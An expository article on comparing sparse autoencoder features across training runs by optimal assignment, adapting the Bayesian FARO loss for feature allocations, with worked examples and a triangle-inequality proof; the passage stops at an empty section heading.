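# Matching sparse autoencoder features across training runs by optimal assignment

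## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why must two runs be matched before they are compared?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, use SAEs to break a model into parts that a person can describe. Each SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Two SAEs that differ only in seed will list their features in different orders, and they may also have learned different features. Telling a reordering from a real difference takes some care, because two SAEs with the same features in different orders can have weights that look nothing alike.

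Researchers train SAEs because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated properties of text. At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of numbers, the activation vector, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, a combination of many neurons. This can work if only a few properties are present at a time. If that explanation is right, the directions are the natural units to study, and an SAE is a way to look for them.

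Some researchers now doubt that neurons are so hard to interpret, among them Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. But learned features are still one of the field's main tools.

### From activation vector to reconstruction

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ coordinates, and let the SAE have $F$ features, usually with $F$ larger than $d$. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the encoder computes one number per feature and the decoder adds up the results:

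$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so most entries of $f(x)$ can be exactly zero. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the feature's encoder row, which determines how strongly it fires on an input. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$, written $d_i$, is its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. A feature consists of its encoder row (with its bias), its decoder direction, and its activation on each input. Some papers call a feature a latent. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary, and the set of tokens on which a feature's activation is above zero is its firing set.

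A feature's encoder row and decoder direction need not be parallel. Bricken and colleagues let them differ so that two features with similar decoder directions can have encoder rows different enough to keep one from firing on the other's inputs.

Training adjusts all the weights to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few features active. The older recipe does this with an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$:

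$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. The directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, there are no biases, and the input is $x = (3, 4)$. Both $3d_1 + 4d_2$ and $5d_3$ reproduce $x$ exactly, but the activations sum to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the loss is lower when only $d_3$ is active. The penalty also shrinks the activation. With only $d_3$ active, the loss is $(5 - f_3)^2 + \lambda f_3$, which is smallest at $f_3 = 5 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation is 4.5, so the reconstruction falls short of the input.

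*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives this shrinkage as one reason to drop the L1 penalty. Its TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and its basic loss is the reconstruction error alone. If the encoder rows in the toy case equal the decoder directions, the three values are 3, 4 and 5. With $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is exact. TopK also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they must search for a $\lambda$ that produces it.

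### Reordering and rescaling

Nothing in these equations depends on which feature comes first. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, a matrix that reorders the entries of a vector, and replace the weights by

$$W_{enc}' = P W_{enc}, \qquad b_{enc}' = P b_{enc}, \qquad W_{dec}' = W_{dec} P^{\top}.$$

ReLU acts on each entry separately, so the new activations are the old ones in a new order, $f'(x) = P f(x)$. The decoder then gives $W_{dec} P^{\top} P f(x) = W_{dec} f(x)$, because $P^{\top} P$ is the identity. The output is the same for every input, and so is the loss. Barring ties, the same holds for TopK, because reordering the entries does not change which $k$ values are largest.

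Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, call such a copy a "shuffled" SAE. It has the same features as the original, so any sensible comparison must give it a perfect score. Comparing the features position by position gives a lower score. If a shuffled copy of the toy dictionary lists its directions as $d_2, d_3, d_1$, the cosines between entries in the same position are 0, 0.8 and 0.6. Their average is 0.47, even though the two dictionaries contain the same directions.

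Features in a ReLU SAE can also be rescaled without changing the reconstruction. If feature $i$'s encoder row and bias are multiplied by a positive number $s$ and its decoder direction is divided by $s$, the activation is multiplied by $s$ and its product with the direction stays the same. This would make activations from two runs incomparable, since each run could scale them differently. It would also undermine the L1 penalty, because training could make every activation tiny and every decoder direction long without changing the reconstruction. The standard remedy is to fix every decoder direction at length one, since $d_i$ and $d_i/s$ can both have length one only if $s = 1$. TopK SAEs have less of this freedom to begin with, because rescaling one feature alone can change whether it ranks among the top $k$.

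The sign of a feature's direction matters because an activation cannot be negative. A feature with direction $d$ can only add positive multiples of $d$, while one with direction $-d$ can only subtract them. Several comparison scores do not distinguish the two. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count two dictionaries as equivalent when their directions agree up to reordering and any non-zero scaling, including negative scaling, so they measure agreement with the absolute value of the cosine. This treats $d$ and $-d$ as equivalent, although they have different effects in an SAE.

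### Finding the best pairing

Unit length takes care of scale. Order needs a search over pairings: give each feature of one SAE its own partner in the other, and choose the partners so that the pairs are as alike as possible overall. This is the linear assignment problem. Given a table of costs $C_{ij}$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, find the permutation $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{i,\pi(i)} .$$

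Suppose run A has features A1 to A3, run B has features B1 to B3, and the distance between a feature in A and a feature in B is one minus the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A greedy method repeatedly matches the closest pair of unmatched features, one from each run, where distance is one minus the cosine. It matches A1–B1 at 0.10, then A2–B2 at 0.30, which leaves A3–B3 at 0.90, for a total of 1.30. Matching A1–B2, A2–B3 and A3–B1 instead gives a total of 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.90. The greedy total is higher because the method matches B1 to A1, which had a good alternative, and leaves A3 with no close match. The average cosine is 0.57 for the greedy matching and 0.70 for the better one.

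With three features there are only six pairings, so checking them all would show that 0.90 is the minimum total cost. A neater proof also works for large tables. It assigns the numbers 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 to the rows and 0, 0.10 and 0.20 to the columns. In every cell, the row number plus the column number is at most the cost in that cell. A complete pairing uses each row and each column exactly once, so its total cost is at least the sum of all six numbers, which is 0.90.

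In 1955, Kuhn's *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* turned this kind of argument into an algorithm. Kuhn assigned $n$ people to $n$ jobs so as to maximise the sum of their ratings, with a "budget" in the role of the charges. Because the number of pairs is fixed, maximising summed cosine is equivalent to minimising summed cost. The method adjusts the charges until they certify an optimal pairing, so it doesn't have to check every possible pairing. For two SAEs with 32,768 features each, the number of possible pairings has more than 130,000 digits. The standard algorithm's running time grows as $n^3$, which is manageable but substantial. In a blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and Belrose's study, reports a running time of eight hours and memory use of over 300 gigabytes for SAEs with 131,000 features.

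Pairing SAEs this way is now routine. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, uses it to compare SAEs trained with different seeds. An alternative is to match each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several features share the same match. In the table above, this would match both A1 and A3 to B1 and leave B3 unmatched. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, prefer this many-to-one rule because it takes less computation and gives each feature its own score. However, it cannot show that the two dictionaries correspond feature for feature.

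Optimal assignment gives every feature a partner even when the two dictionaries are unrelated, so a match alone is little evidence that two features are similar. How good a match is depends on the measure used to fill the cost matrix, and there are several to choose from.

### Five meanings of "the same feature"

Take feature $i$ of run A, with activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ of run B, with $f_j'$ and $d_j'$.

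Two features from different runs may have the same decoder direction, meaning that the cosine similarity of $d_i$ and $d_j'$ is one. Checking this requires only the weights, which helps explain why the comparison is popular.

Features $f_i$ and $f_j'$ may have the same firing set, meaning that they are above zero on exactly the same tokens. Bayesian statisticians compare firing sets in a closely related problem, using a distance called FARO loss. Bricken and colleagues use a related, graded measure, the correlation between two features' activations over a fixed set of data, which also reflects how strongly each feature fires.

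Two features can have the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, constructs an example by copying an SAE, keeping every decoder direction in place and moving the encoder rows, with their biases, to different features. Two features can also fire on the same tokens and add quite different vectors there.

A stricter requirement is the same contribution at the layer, $f_i(x)\, d_i = f_j'(x)\, d_j'$ for every input. Li measures the departure from it by the squared difference between the two contributions, summed over tokens and divided by the squared size of the first. Because decoder directions have length one, multiplying out the square gives

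$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2 r c \rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the ratio of the second list's length to the first's. Direction is one ingredient of three. With $c = \rho = 0.9$ and equal strength ($r = 1$), the error is already 0.38. If the directions are identical but the firing sets do not overlap, then $\rho = 0$ and the error is 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from a partner that never fires at all.

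Two features can also be the same in their effect on the model's output. Ablating a feature means subtracting its contribution from the activation vector and running the rest of the model. If $h$ is the layer's activation vector on an input, $a_i$ the feature's contribution to it, and $g$ the later layers, the effect is $g(h - a_i) - g(h)$. Two features with exactly the same contribution have the same effect, and they also share a direction and a firing set, provided they fire at all. None of this is guaranteed when the contributions are only approximately equal. Later layers may amplify a small difference between two contributions or remove a large one.

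The last meaning applies to groups. Several features of run A may span the same subspace as several features of run B, although no single direction recurs. For example, suppose run A has the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in a plane, and run B has the same two rotated by 45 degrees. No cosine across the runs exceeds 0.71, yet both pairs span the plane. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, when a feature fails to reappear, the new dictionary may lack that direction altogether, or it may describe the same region with different axes. Spanning the same subspace is a weak kind of sameness. Activations cannot be negative, so the two pairs in the example reach different quarters of the plane. For large groups, this sameness can also become trivial, since any $d$ linearly independent directions span all of a $d$-dimensional space.

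### What depends on the answer

Explaining features is slow, and Song and colleagues point out that without a reliable correspondence between features, researchers must start again with every new SAE. The kind of correspondence they need depends on the use. If a researcher labelled a feature by reading the inputs it fires on, the label should carry over to a partner that fires on nearly the same inputs. Someone who wants to remove a feature to change the model's behaviour needs a partner with the same effect on the model, which a matching label does not guarantee.

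Paulo and Belrose quote an early hope that researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. That check depends on the list being complete. If a second seed yields a feature with no counterpart in the first run, under any of the five meanings, the first list had a gap. Paulo and Belrose found that different seeds do produce substantially different features, and they came to regard an SAE as one useful decomposition among several. Agreement between runs would not show that the list is complete either, since two SAEs with the same architecture and training data can miss the same rare feature.

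## How do Bayesian statisticians compare two unordered feature sets of different sizes?

Each firing set is a subset of tokens, so an SAE's firing sets form an unordered collection of possibly overlapping subsets. Bayesian statisticians call such a collection a feature allocation. In a medical study, for example, the items might be hospital patients, and each feature the set of patients who share some unrecorded disease. *Comparison and Bayesian Estimation of Feature Allocations* (Dahl, Johnson and Andros, 2022) introduced FARO loss, short for "feature allocations reordered optimally", to compare two feature allocations.

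Broderick, Pitman and Jordan (2013), in *Feature allocations, probability functions, and paintboxes*, define a feature allocation of $n$ items as a multiset of non-empty subsets of those items. A multiset is an unordered collection that can contain the same member more than once. One of their examples, for six items, is $\{2,3\}, \{2,4,6\}, \{3\}, \{3\}$. Item 2 has two features, items 1 and 5 have none, and two separate features contain only item 3. A clustering is the special case in which every item belongs to exactly one subset.

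For computation, statisticians write the allocation as a binary matrix $Z$ with items in rows and features in columns. The entry $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if item $i$ has feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. The example becomes

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 1&0&1&1\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The features in an allocation have no order, so the order of the columns of $Z$ has no meaning. An all-zero column stands for a feature that no item has, so adding such columns leaves the allocation unchanged. An all-zero row, however, means that the item has no features. Repeated columns also count, so deleting one of the two copies of $\{3\}$ would give a different allocation.

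One way to deal with column order is to read each column from top to bottom as a binary number and sort the columns from largest to smallest. Two matrices without empty columns then describe the same allocation exactly when their sorted forms are identical. Sorting is a poor basis for distance, though. For example, the features $\{1,5,6\}$ and $\{2,3,4\}$ sort in that order, but removing item 1 from the first feature leaves $\{5,6\}$, which sorts after $\{2,3,4\}$. Only one entry has changed, yet the sorted matrices differ in 11 of their 12 entries.

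### Why one analysis produces thousands of matrices

In these problems, statisticians don't observe the features directly. They might observe each patient's symptoms, for example, and want to know which allocations could explain them. A Bayesian model gives every possible allocation a prior probability and uses the data to update it to a posterior probability. There are far too many allocations to list, so statisticians usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that in the long run visits each allocation in proportion to its posterior probability. It produces a list of the allocations visited, often thousands long.

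The number of features is usually unknown too. A common prior is the Indian buffet process. *The Indian Buffet Process* (Griffiths and Ghahramani, 2011) describes it as a distribution over classes of equivalent binary matrices with a finite number of rows and no limit on the number of columns. For $n$ items, the number of non-empty columns follows a Poisson distribution with mean $m(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$, where the statistician chooses the constant $m$. With 300 items and $m = 1$, the mean is about 6.3.

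The sampler in Ni, Müller and Ji's *Bayesian Double Feature Allocation for Phenotyping with Electronic Health Records* (2018) changes the number of diseases as it goes through the patients one at a time. If no other patient has a disease, the sampler drops that disease's column. Otherwise it redraws whether the current patient has the disease, based on the disease's frequency among the other patients and how well it would explain this patient's symptoms. Then it draws a number of new diseases from a Poisson distribution with mean $m/n$ and proposes adding them for this patient alone. It always accepts them if they make the patient's symptoms more likely. Otherwise it accepts them with probability equal to the likelihood of the symptoms with the new diseases divided by the likelihood without them. Later passes can assign a new disease to more patients.

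So columns appear and disappear between samples, and the same disease may be in column 2 of one sample and column 5 of another. How much the number of features varies depends on the data. *The generalized lower triangular process prior* (2026) reports a posterior probability of exactly five features for random subsamples of a single dataset, and it is 0.99 in some subsamples and 0.58 in another. The number varies much more in the 3,000 samples that Warr, Dahl and colleagues (2022) drew from Alzheimer's brain-imaging data for *The Attraction Indian Buffet Distribution*. These samples cover 62 items and have from 5 to 94 features.

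Averaging the matrices entry by entry doesn't give a usable summary. If two samples hold the same two features in opposite orders, their average has a half wherever the two columns differ. The standard Bayesian approach is to choose a loss $L$, a measure of how far apart two allocations are, and report the allocation with the lowest average loss over the $B$ samples:

$$\hat{Z} = \arg\min_{Z'} \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} L(Z_b, Z').$$

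Statisticians needed a distance between unordered feature sets before they could report a single answer. Researchers comparing two SAEs want the distance itself, but it must meet the same requirements.

### Earlier losses and where they fail

The simplest choice is zero-one loss, which is 0 if two allocations are identical and 1 otherwise. Minimising its expected value gives the most probable allocation. Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, object to using it for clusterings because it penalises one misplaced item as much as many. The same objection applies to features. Lee, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian feature allocation model for tumor heterogeneity*, simulated 100 mutations spread over four haplotypes, which are sets of mutations that occur together. In the simulated truth, haplotype 3 had mutations 1 to 85 and haplotype 4 had mutations 1 to 90. Their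 estimate put mutations 86 to 90 in both, which made the two haplotypes identical. Zero-one loss would penalise those five wrong entries as much as two hundred.

It is also hard to minimise from samples alone. The sampler would have to visit the same allocation several times to identify the most probable one, but even 25 items and four features allow $2^{100}$ matrices, about $10^{30}$.

A second approach counts the features that each pair of items shares, instead of comparing columns. These counts are the entries of $ZZ^{\top}$, and they stay the same when columns are reordered or empty ones are added. In *A Bayesian Feature Allocation Model for Identification of Cell Subpopulations*, Lui, Lee and colleagues (2020) chose the estimate whose counts were closest, in squared error, to the average over the samples.

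The counts of shared features don't uniquely determine the allocation. Dahl and colleagues give a counterexample with two allocations of six items. Item 1 has no features in either allocation, and the other five items can be grouped into the blocks $A = \{2,4\}$, $B = \{3\}$ and $C = \{5,6\}$. The first allocation has three features, $A \cup B$, $A \cup C$ and $B \cup C$. The second has four, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $A \cup B \cup C$. In both allocations, two items from the same block share two features and two items from different blocks share one. The two matrices of counts are identical, so a loss based on them is zero even though the allocations have no feature in common. Clusterings don't have this problem, because knowing which pairs of items belong together determines the clusters.

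Lee and colleagues compared the columns themselves. They counted the items on which column $j$ of one matrix differs from column $k$ of the other, then took the smallest total over all ways of pairing the columns. This is the Hamming distance minimised over column orders, which Ni and colleagues also used. It gives partial credit for columns that agree on some items, and it is zero only when the columns match.

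But it requires equal numbers of columns. Both teams first found the most probable number of features and then estimated the allocation conditional on that number, ignoring every posterior draw with a different count. In the subsample above, where five features had a probability of 0.58, this would discard 42% of the draws. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) still does this for clusterings, keeping only the draws with the chosen numbers of clusters before aligning and averaging them. To avoid a varying count, Lui and colleagues fixed the number of features in each analysis and used model selection to choose among several numbers.

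The remaining difficulty is searching over column orders. According to Dahl and colleagues, the double feature allocation study tried every order. Six features have 720 possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800.

### Building FARO loss

FARO loss keeps the column-by-column comparison and removes both restrictions. Let the first allocation have features $S_1, S_2, \dots$ and the second $T_1, T_2, \dots$. The first step is to pad the smaller matrix with all-zero columns until both matrices have $K$ columns. This is legitimate because an empty column carries no meaning.

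The second step fills in a $K \times K$ table of costs. Pairing feature $S_j$ with feature $T_k$ costs

$$C_{jk} = a\,|S_j \setminus T_k| + b\,|T_k \setminus S_j| ,$$

where $|S_j \setminus T_k|$ is the number of items in $S_j$ but not in $T_k$. The penalties $a$ and $b$ are positive and add up to 2. With $a = b = 1$, the cost is the ordinary Hamming distance between the two columns.

The last step finds the cheapest one-to-one pairing:

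$$L(Z, \hat{Z}) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{K} C_{j,\pi(j)} .$$

This is the linear assignment problem, so an exact solver can find the minimum without trying all $K!$ orders. Lee and colleagues' formula already had this form, but with only three or four haplotypes, a faster method would have helped little.

Suppose the first allocation of six items is $\{1,2,3\}, \{4,5\}$ and the second is $\{4,5\}, \{1,2\}, \{6\}$. The first has one fewer feature, so we add an empty feature, $\varnothing$, to it. With $a = b = 1$, the costs are as follows.

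| | {4,5} | {1,2} | {6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| {4,5} | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| ∅ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The smallest entries in the three rows are 1, 0 and 1. They lie in different columns, so they form a valid pairing, and no pairing can have a total below the sum of the row minima. The loss is therefore 2. One unit comes from item 3, which is missing from $\{1,2\}$, and the other from the feature $\{6\}$, which has no counterpart. Comparing the columns in the order listed would give $5 + 4 + 1 = 10$.

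When the penalties are equal, the loss is the smallest number of single-entry flips that turns one allocation into the other. The two allocations built from the blocks $A$, $B$ and $C$ have the same shared-feature counts, but the loss between them is 4.

Dahl and colleagues solve the assignment with the Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, a faster successor to the Hungarian algorithm whose running time also grows as $K^3$. They timed it against full enumeration on random matrices with 100 rows, averaging over 100 repetitions.

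| Features $K$ | Orders $K!$ | Enumeration (ms) | Assignment (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 58.12 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 6,444.61 | 0.05 |

Finding the best allocation among 3,000 samples by comparing each with every other takes about nine million comparisons. With ten features, enumeration takes six seconds per comparison, so the full search would take nearly two years, against seven and a half minutes by assignment. The Alzheimer's samples most often have 77 features, which is too many for enumeration. Dahl and colleagues found the best of those samples in 151 seconds on a 32-core server.

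### What unequal penalties do

Because $a + b = 2$, the cost of a pair can also be written in terms of what the two features share:

$$C_{jk} = a\,|S_j| + b\,|T_k| - 2\,|S_j \cap T_k| .$$

Every pairing uses each feature exactly once, so the first two terms add up to the same total whichever pairing is chosen. Let $|Z|$ be the number of ones in $Z$, and let $M$ be the largest total overlap that any one-to-one pairing can reach. Then

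$$L(Z, \hat{Z}) = a\,|Z| + b\,|\hat{Z}| - 2M .$$

In the worked example, both matrices contain five ones and the best total overlap is 4, which gives $5 + 5 - 8 = 2$ again.

The formula also shows that the penalties don't affect which features are paired. The best pairing is always the one with the most overlap. The penalties only change the weight on the size of each matrix. Compared with equal penalties, the loss changes by $(a - 1)(|Z| - |\hat{Z}|)$. In the worked case $|Z| = |\hat{Z}|$, so the loss is 2 for every $a$.

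Penalties matter when someone uses the loss to pick an estimate, because they raise or lower the loss of large estimates. Dahl and colleagues varied $a$ on the Alzheimer's samples and searched for the best estimate at each value with FANGS, their search algorithm for a consensus allocation.

| $a$ | Features in estimate | Ones in estimate | Average items per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85 | 1,722 | 20.3 |
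| 0.1 | 81 | 790 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 446 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 74 | 338 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 242 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | 27 | 112 | 4.1 |
| 1.99 | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |

Lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.01 adds only 11 features to the estimate, but the average feature grows from under 5 items to about 20. When $a$ is high, whole features disappear from the estimate.

The results in the table make sense if the loss takes the estimate first and the sample second, so that $a$ is the penalty for an entry that the estimate has and the sample lacks. The preprint writes them in the other order, which would make $a$ the penalty for an entry that the sample has and the estimate lacks. A low $a$ should then give a sparse estimate, but the table shows the opposite. Suppose an entry equals 1 in a proportion $p$ of the samples, after we align their columns with the estimate. Including it adds $a(1-p)$ to the average loss and leaving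 it out adds $bp$, so including it gives a lower loss when $p > a/2$. Dahl and colleagues use this cut-off to start their search. At $a = 1.99$ an entry has to appear in more than 99.5% of the aligned samples, which explains why so few survive.

With unequal penalties, the distance from $Z$ to $\hat{Z}$ can differ from the distance from $\hat{Z}$ to $Z$, which is reasonable when one matrix is an estimate and the other stands in for the truth. Neither of two SAE runs stands in for the truth, and setting $a = b = 1$ treats them alike. These values are also the defaults in the accompanying R package. Its manual, *Feature Allocation Neighborhood Greedy Search Algorithm* (2026), describes a function that returns the loss and, on request, the column orders that produce it.

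### Padding against trimming

One could instead equalise the counts by removing columns from the larger matrix. Dahl and colleagues report that Ni, Ji and Müller (2019) do this in *Consensus Monte Carlo for Random Subsets using Shared Anchors*. If the removed columns are those without a good partner, the worked case loses the feature $\{6\}$ and its cost drops from 2 to 1.

Trimming ignores extra features, so the result no longer behaves like a distance. The allocation $\{4,5\}$ would be at distance zero from both $\{4,5\}, \{6\}$ and from $\{4,5\}, \{1,2,3\}$. But those two have the same number of features, so nothing is trimmed and they are 4 apart.

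Trimming can be defensible when the only question is whether a method found the true features. *The generalized lower triangular process prior* uses trimming to score samples against a known matrix in simulations. The procedure takes the true columns in order, matches each to the most similar unused column of the sample, discards any surplus columns, and fills in zeros if the sample has too few. As a result, a sample that contains all the true columns plus ten spurious ones looks perfect. The matching is also greedy, so it may not be the best overall.

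Padding and trimming are unnecessary when every sample has the same number of features, as in *A Joint Bayesian Boolean Matrix Factorization* (2026). The paper aligns samples to a reference with the Hungarian algorithm and measures the similarity of two features by the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of items they share divided by the number in at least one of them. Large and small features therefore count equally in the pairing, whereas under FARO loss a large feature can contribute far more overlap than a small one.

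FARO loss pads the smaller matrix with just enough empty columns to match the larger one. Adding more empty columns to both matrices would not change the loss. The extra columns would only make it possible to leave a feature $S$ of the first allocation and a feature $T$ of the second both unmatched, which adds $a|S| + b|T|$ to the loss. Pairing them with each other adds $a|S| + b|T| - 2|S \cap T|$, which is never more.

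This swap implies that adding one empty column to each matrix leaves the minimum cost unchanged. The minimum cannot rise, because any pairing of the original columns extends to the enlarged matrices at no extra cost by pairing the two new empty columns with each other. It also cannot fall. If a minimum-cost pairing of the enlarged matrices pairs two empty columns, deleting that pair leaves a pairing of the original size with the same cost. Otherwise, some $S$ and some $T$ each have an empty partner. Pairing $S$ with $T$ and the two empty columns with each other cannot raise the cost, and the empty pair can then be deleted. Repeating the argument covers any amount of padding.

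If $S$ and $T$ have no items in common, pairing them adds the same loss as leaving both unmatched, so FARO can pair them.

### The triangle inequality

A metric must be zero only between identical objects, be the same in both directions, and satisfy the triangle inequality, $L(X, W) \le L(X, Y) + L(Y, W)$. The triangle inequality guarantees that two allocations close to a common reference are also fairly close to each other. FARO loss meets the first condition because it is zero only when every feature has an exact copy as its partner, and it meets the second when $a = b$. Dahl and colleagues state that FARO loss is a quasi-metric for any allowed penalties, meaning that it satisfies the first and third conditions but may differ by direction.

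The statement is correct, but the proof in their 2022 preprint has a gap. The proof replaces one matrix by its complement, switching every 0 and 1, so that the minimum over column orders becomes a maximum. It then uses the fact that if several functions all satisfy the triangle inequality, so does their maximum. But the complemented functions do not satisfy it. With one item, one feature and equal penalties, each matrix is a single bit, and the complemented cost is 1 for two equal bits and 0 for two different ones. Going from 0 to 1 and back to 0 therefore has a total cost of 0, while going from 0 to 0 directly has a cost of 1.

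The triangle inequality can also be proved directly. We pad all three allocations to the same number of columns, which the previous argument allows. We write $H(X, Y)$ for the cost when the columns stay where they are, and $\pi Y$ for $Y$ with its columns in the order $\pi$. For fixed columns, the triangle inequality holds entry by entry. Changing a 1 to a 0 has cost $a$, and going through an intermediate entry still requires that change in one of the two steps. The same argument applies to changing a 0 to a 1, which has cost $b$.

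Now let $\pi$ be the best order for comparing $Y$ with $X$, so that $H(X, \pi Y) = L(X, Y)$, and let $\sigma$ be the best order for comparing $W$ with $Y$, so that $H(Y, \sigma W) = L(Y, W)$. Reordering the columns of two matrices in the same way leaves the cost between them unchanged, because the same columns still face each other. Hence $H(\pi Y, \pi\sigma W) = H(Y, \sigma W)$, and

$$L(X, W) \;\le\; H(X, \pi\sigma W) \;\le\; H(X, \pi Y) + H(\pi Y, \pi\sigma W) \;=\; L(X, Y) + L(Y, W).$$

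The first step holds because $\pi\sigma$ is one of the orders over which $L(X, W)$ is minimized, though it need not be the best one. If $Y$ has no features, all pairings with it are equally good, so matching $X$ to $W$ through $Y$ may pair $\{1\}$ with $\{2\}$ even when $X$ and $W$ are identical.

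## What happens when the Bayesian distance is applied to two sparse autoencoders?

FARO loss compares two binary matrices that have the same rows. Running two SAEs on the same $n$ tokens gives one such matrix for each SAE, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. An entry is 1 if the feature fires on that token and 0 otherwise. No published study appears to have used FARO loss this way, so the proofs and worked examples below are new unless a source is cited.

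Much of the Bayesian construction carries over unchanged. A shuffled copy of an SAE has the same columns in a different order, so its loss is zero. Multiplying a feature's activations by a positive number doesn't change where it fires, so the comparison doesn't require unit-length decoder directions. The penalties stay at $a = b = 1$.

Padding also has a natural meaning, because a dead feature (one that never fires) is an empty column and affects the loss exactly as padding does. SAEs can have many dead features. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) trained SAEs with 10,000 features on a model of single-cell data, and an average of 4,659 were dead across three seeds. The number varied slightly by seed, so two of these SAEs would have different numbers of live features despite their equal nominal size. A comparison of decoder directions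 would include the dead features unless someone removed them first.

For TopK SAEs the loss is easy to interpret. If $k$ features are active on every token, each matrix contains $nk$ ones, and the loss is $2nk - 2M$, where $M$ is again the largest total overlap. Dividing by $2nk$ gives

$$\text{normalised loss} = 1 - \frac{M}{nk} .$$

Here $M/n$ is the average number of active features per token whose partners are also active. If this average is 16 and each token has 64 active features, the normalised loss is 0.75. The formula assumes that the $k$ selected values are all positive. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, found that trained TopK SAEs almost never select a negative value.

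Dividing by the number of matrix entries instead would be misleading. With 4,096 features and $k = 64$, two runs with no overlap differ in only 128 entries per token, so they would appear to agree on 97% of entries.

### Frequent features dominate

Suppose a feature fires on 100,000 of a million tokens in each run, and the two versions disagree on 10,000 tokens. They share 95,000 tokens, so most researchers would call them the same feature, but the pair adds 10,000 to the distance. Suppose each run also has 100 rare features, each firing on 50 tokens, and no rare feature in one run shares a token with any rare feature in the other. Each rare pair adds 50 + 50 = 100, so the 100 completely mismatched pairs together add 10,000, the same as the one closely matched pair.

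Firing rates in trained SAEs are uneven enough for this to matter. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that they move towards a Zipf distribution during training, in which a feature's firing rate is inversely proportional to its rank. Suppose an SAE with 32,768 features follows this distribution exactly, with ten features active on the average token. The most frequent 1% of features then account for 58% of all firings, and the rarer half account for 6%. If the frequent half matched perfectly across two runs and the 16,384 rarer features had no counterpart, the normalised loss would be only 0.06.

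The weighting can also change which features are matched. Suppose A1 and B1 each fire on 1,000 tokens, and A2 and B2 each fire on 50. A2 and B2 share 40 tokens, which are also the only tokens A1 and B1 share. B1 fires on every token where A2 fires, and A1 fires on every token where B2 fires.

| Pairing | Cost of each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A1–B1, A2–B2 | 1,920 and 20 | 1,940 |
| A1–B2, A2–B1 | 950 and 950 | 1,900 |

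FARO loss uses the second pairing. It matches each of the two rare features with a feature that fires 20 times as often, even though the rare features fire together on 40 of the 60 tokens where either fires.

### Being paired is weak evidence

Matching with FARO loss can pair features that have no tokens in common, because the loss is no higher than if both were left unmatched. In the example with 100 rare features in each run, all $100!$ ways of pairing them have the same total loss, so the solver returns an arbitrary one. The resulting list does not distinguish these pairs from real matches.

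Requiring paired features to share at least one token doesn't help much. If two features fire independently, each on 50 of a million tokens, their expected overlap is $50 \times 50 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.0025$ tokens. But if the other run has 10,000 such features, a given feature will share a token with about 25 of them by chance. The best pairing will include many of these chance matches, because each one adds to the total overlap. Anyone using the pairing therefore needs to report each pair's overlap and set a minimum well above one token before calling two features the same.

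### Strength and direction

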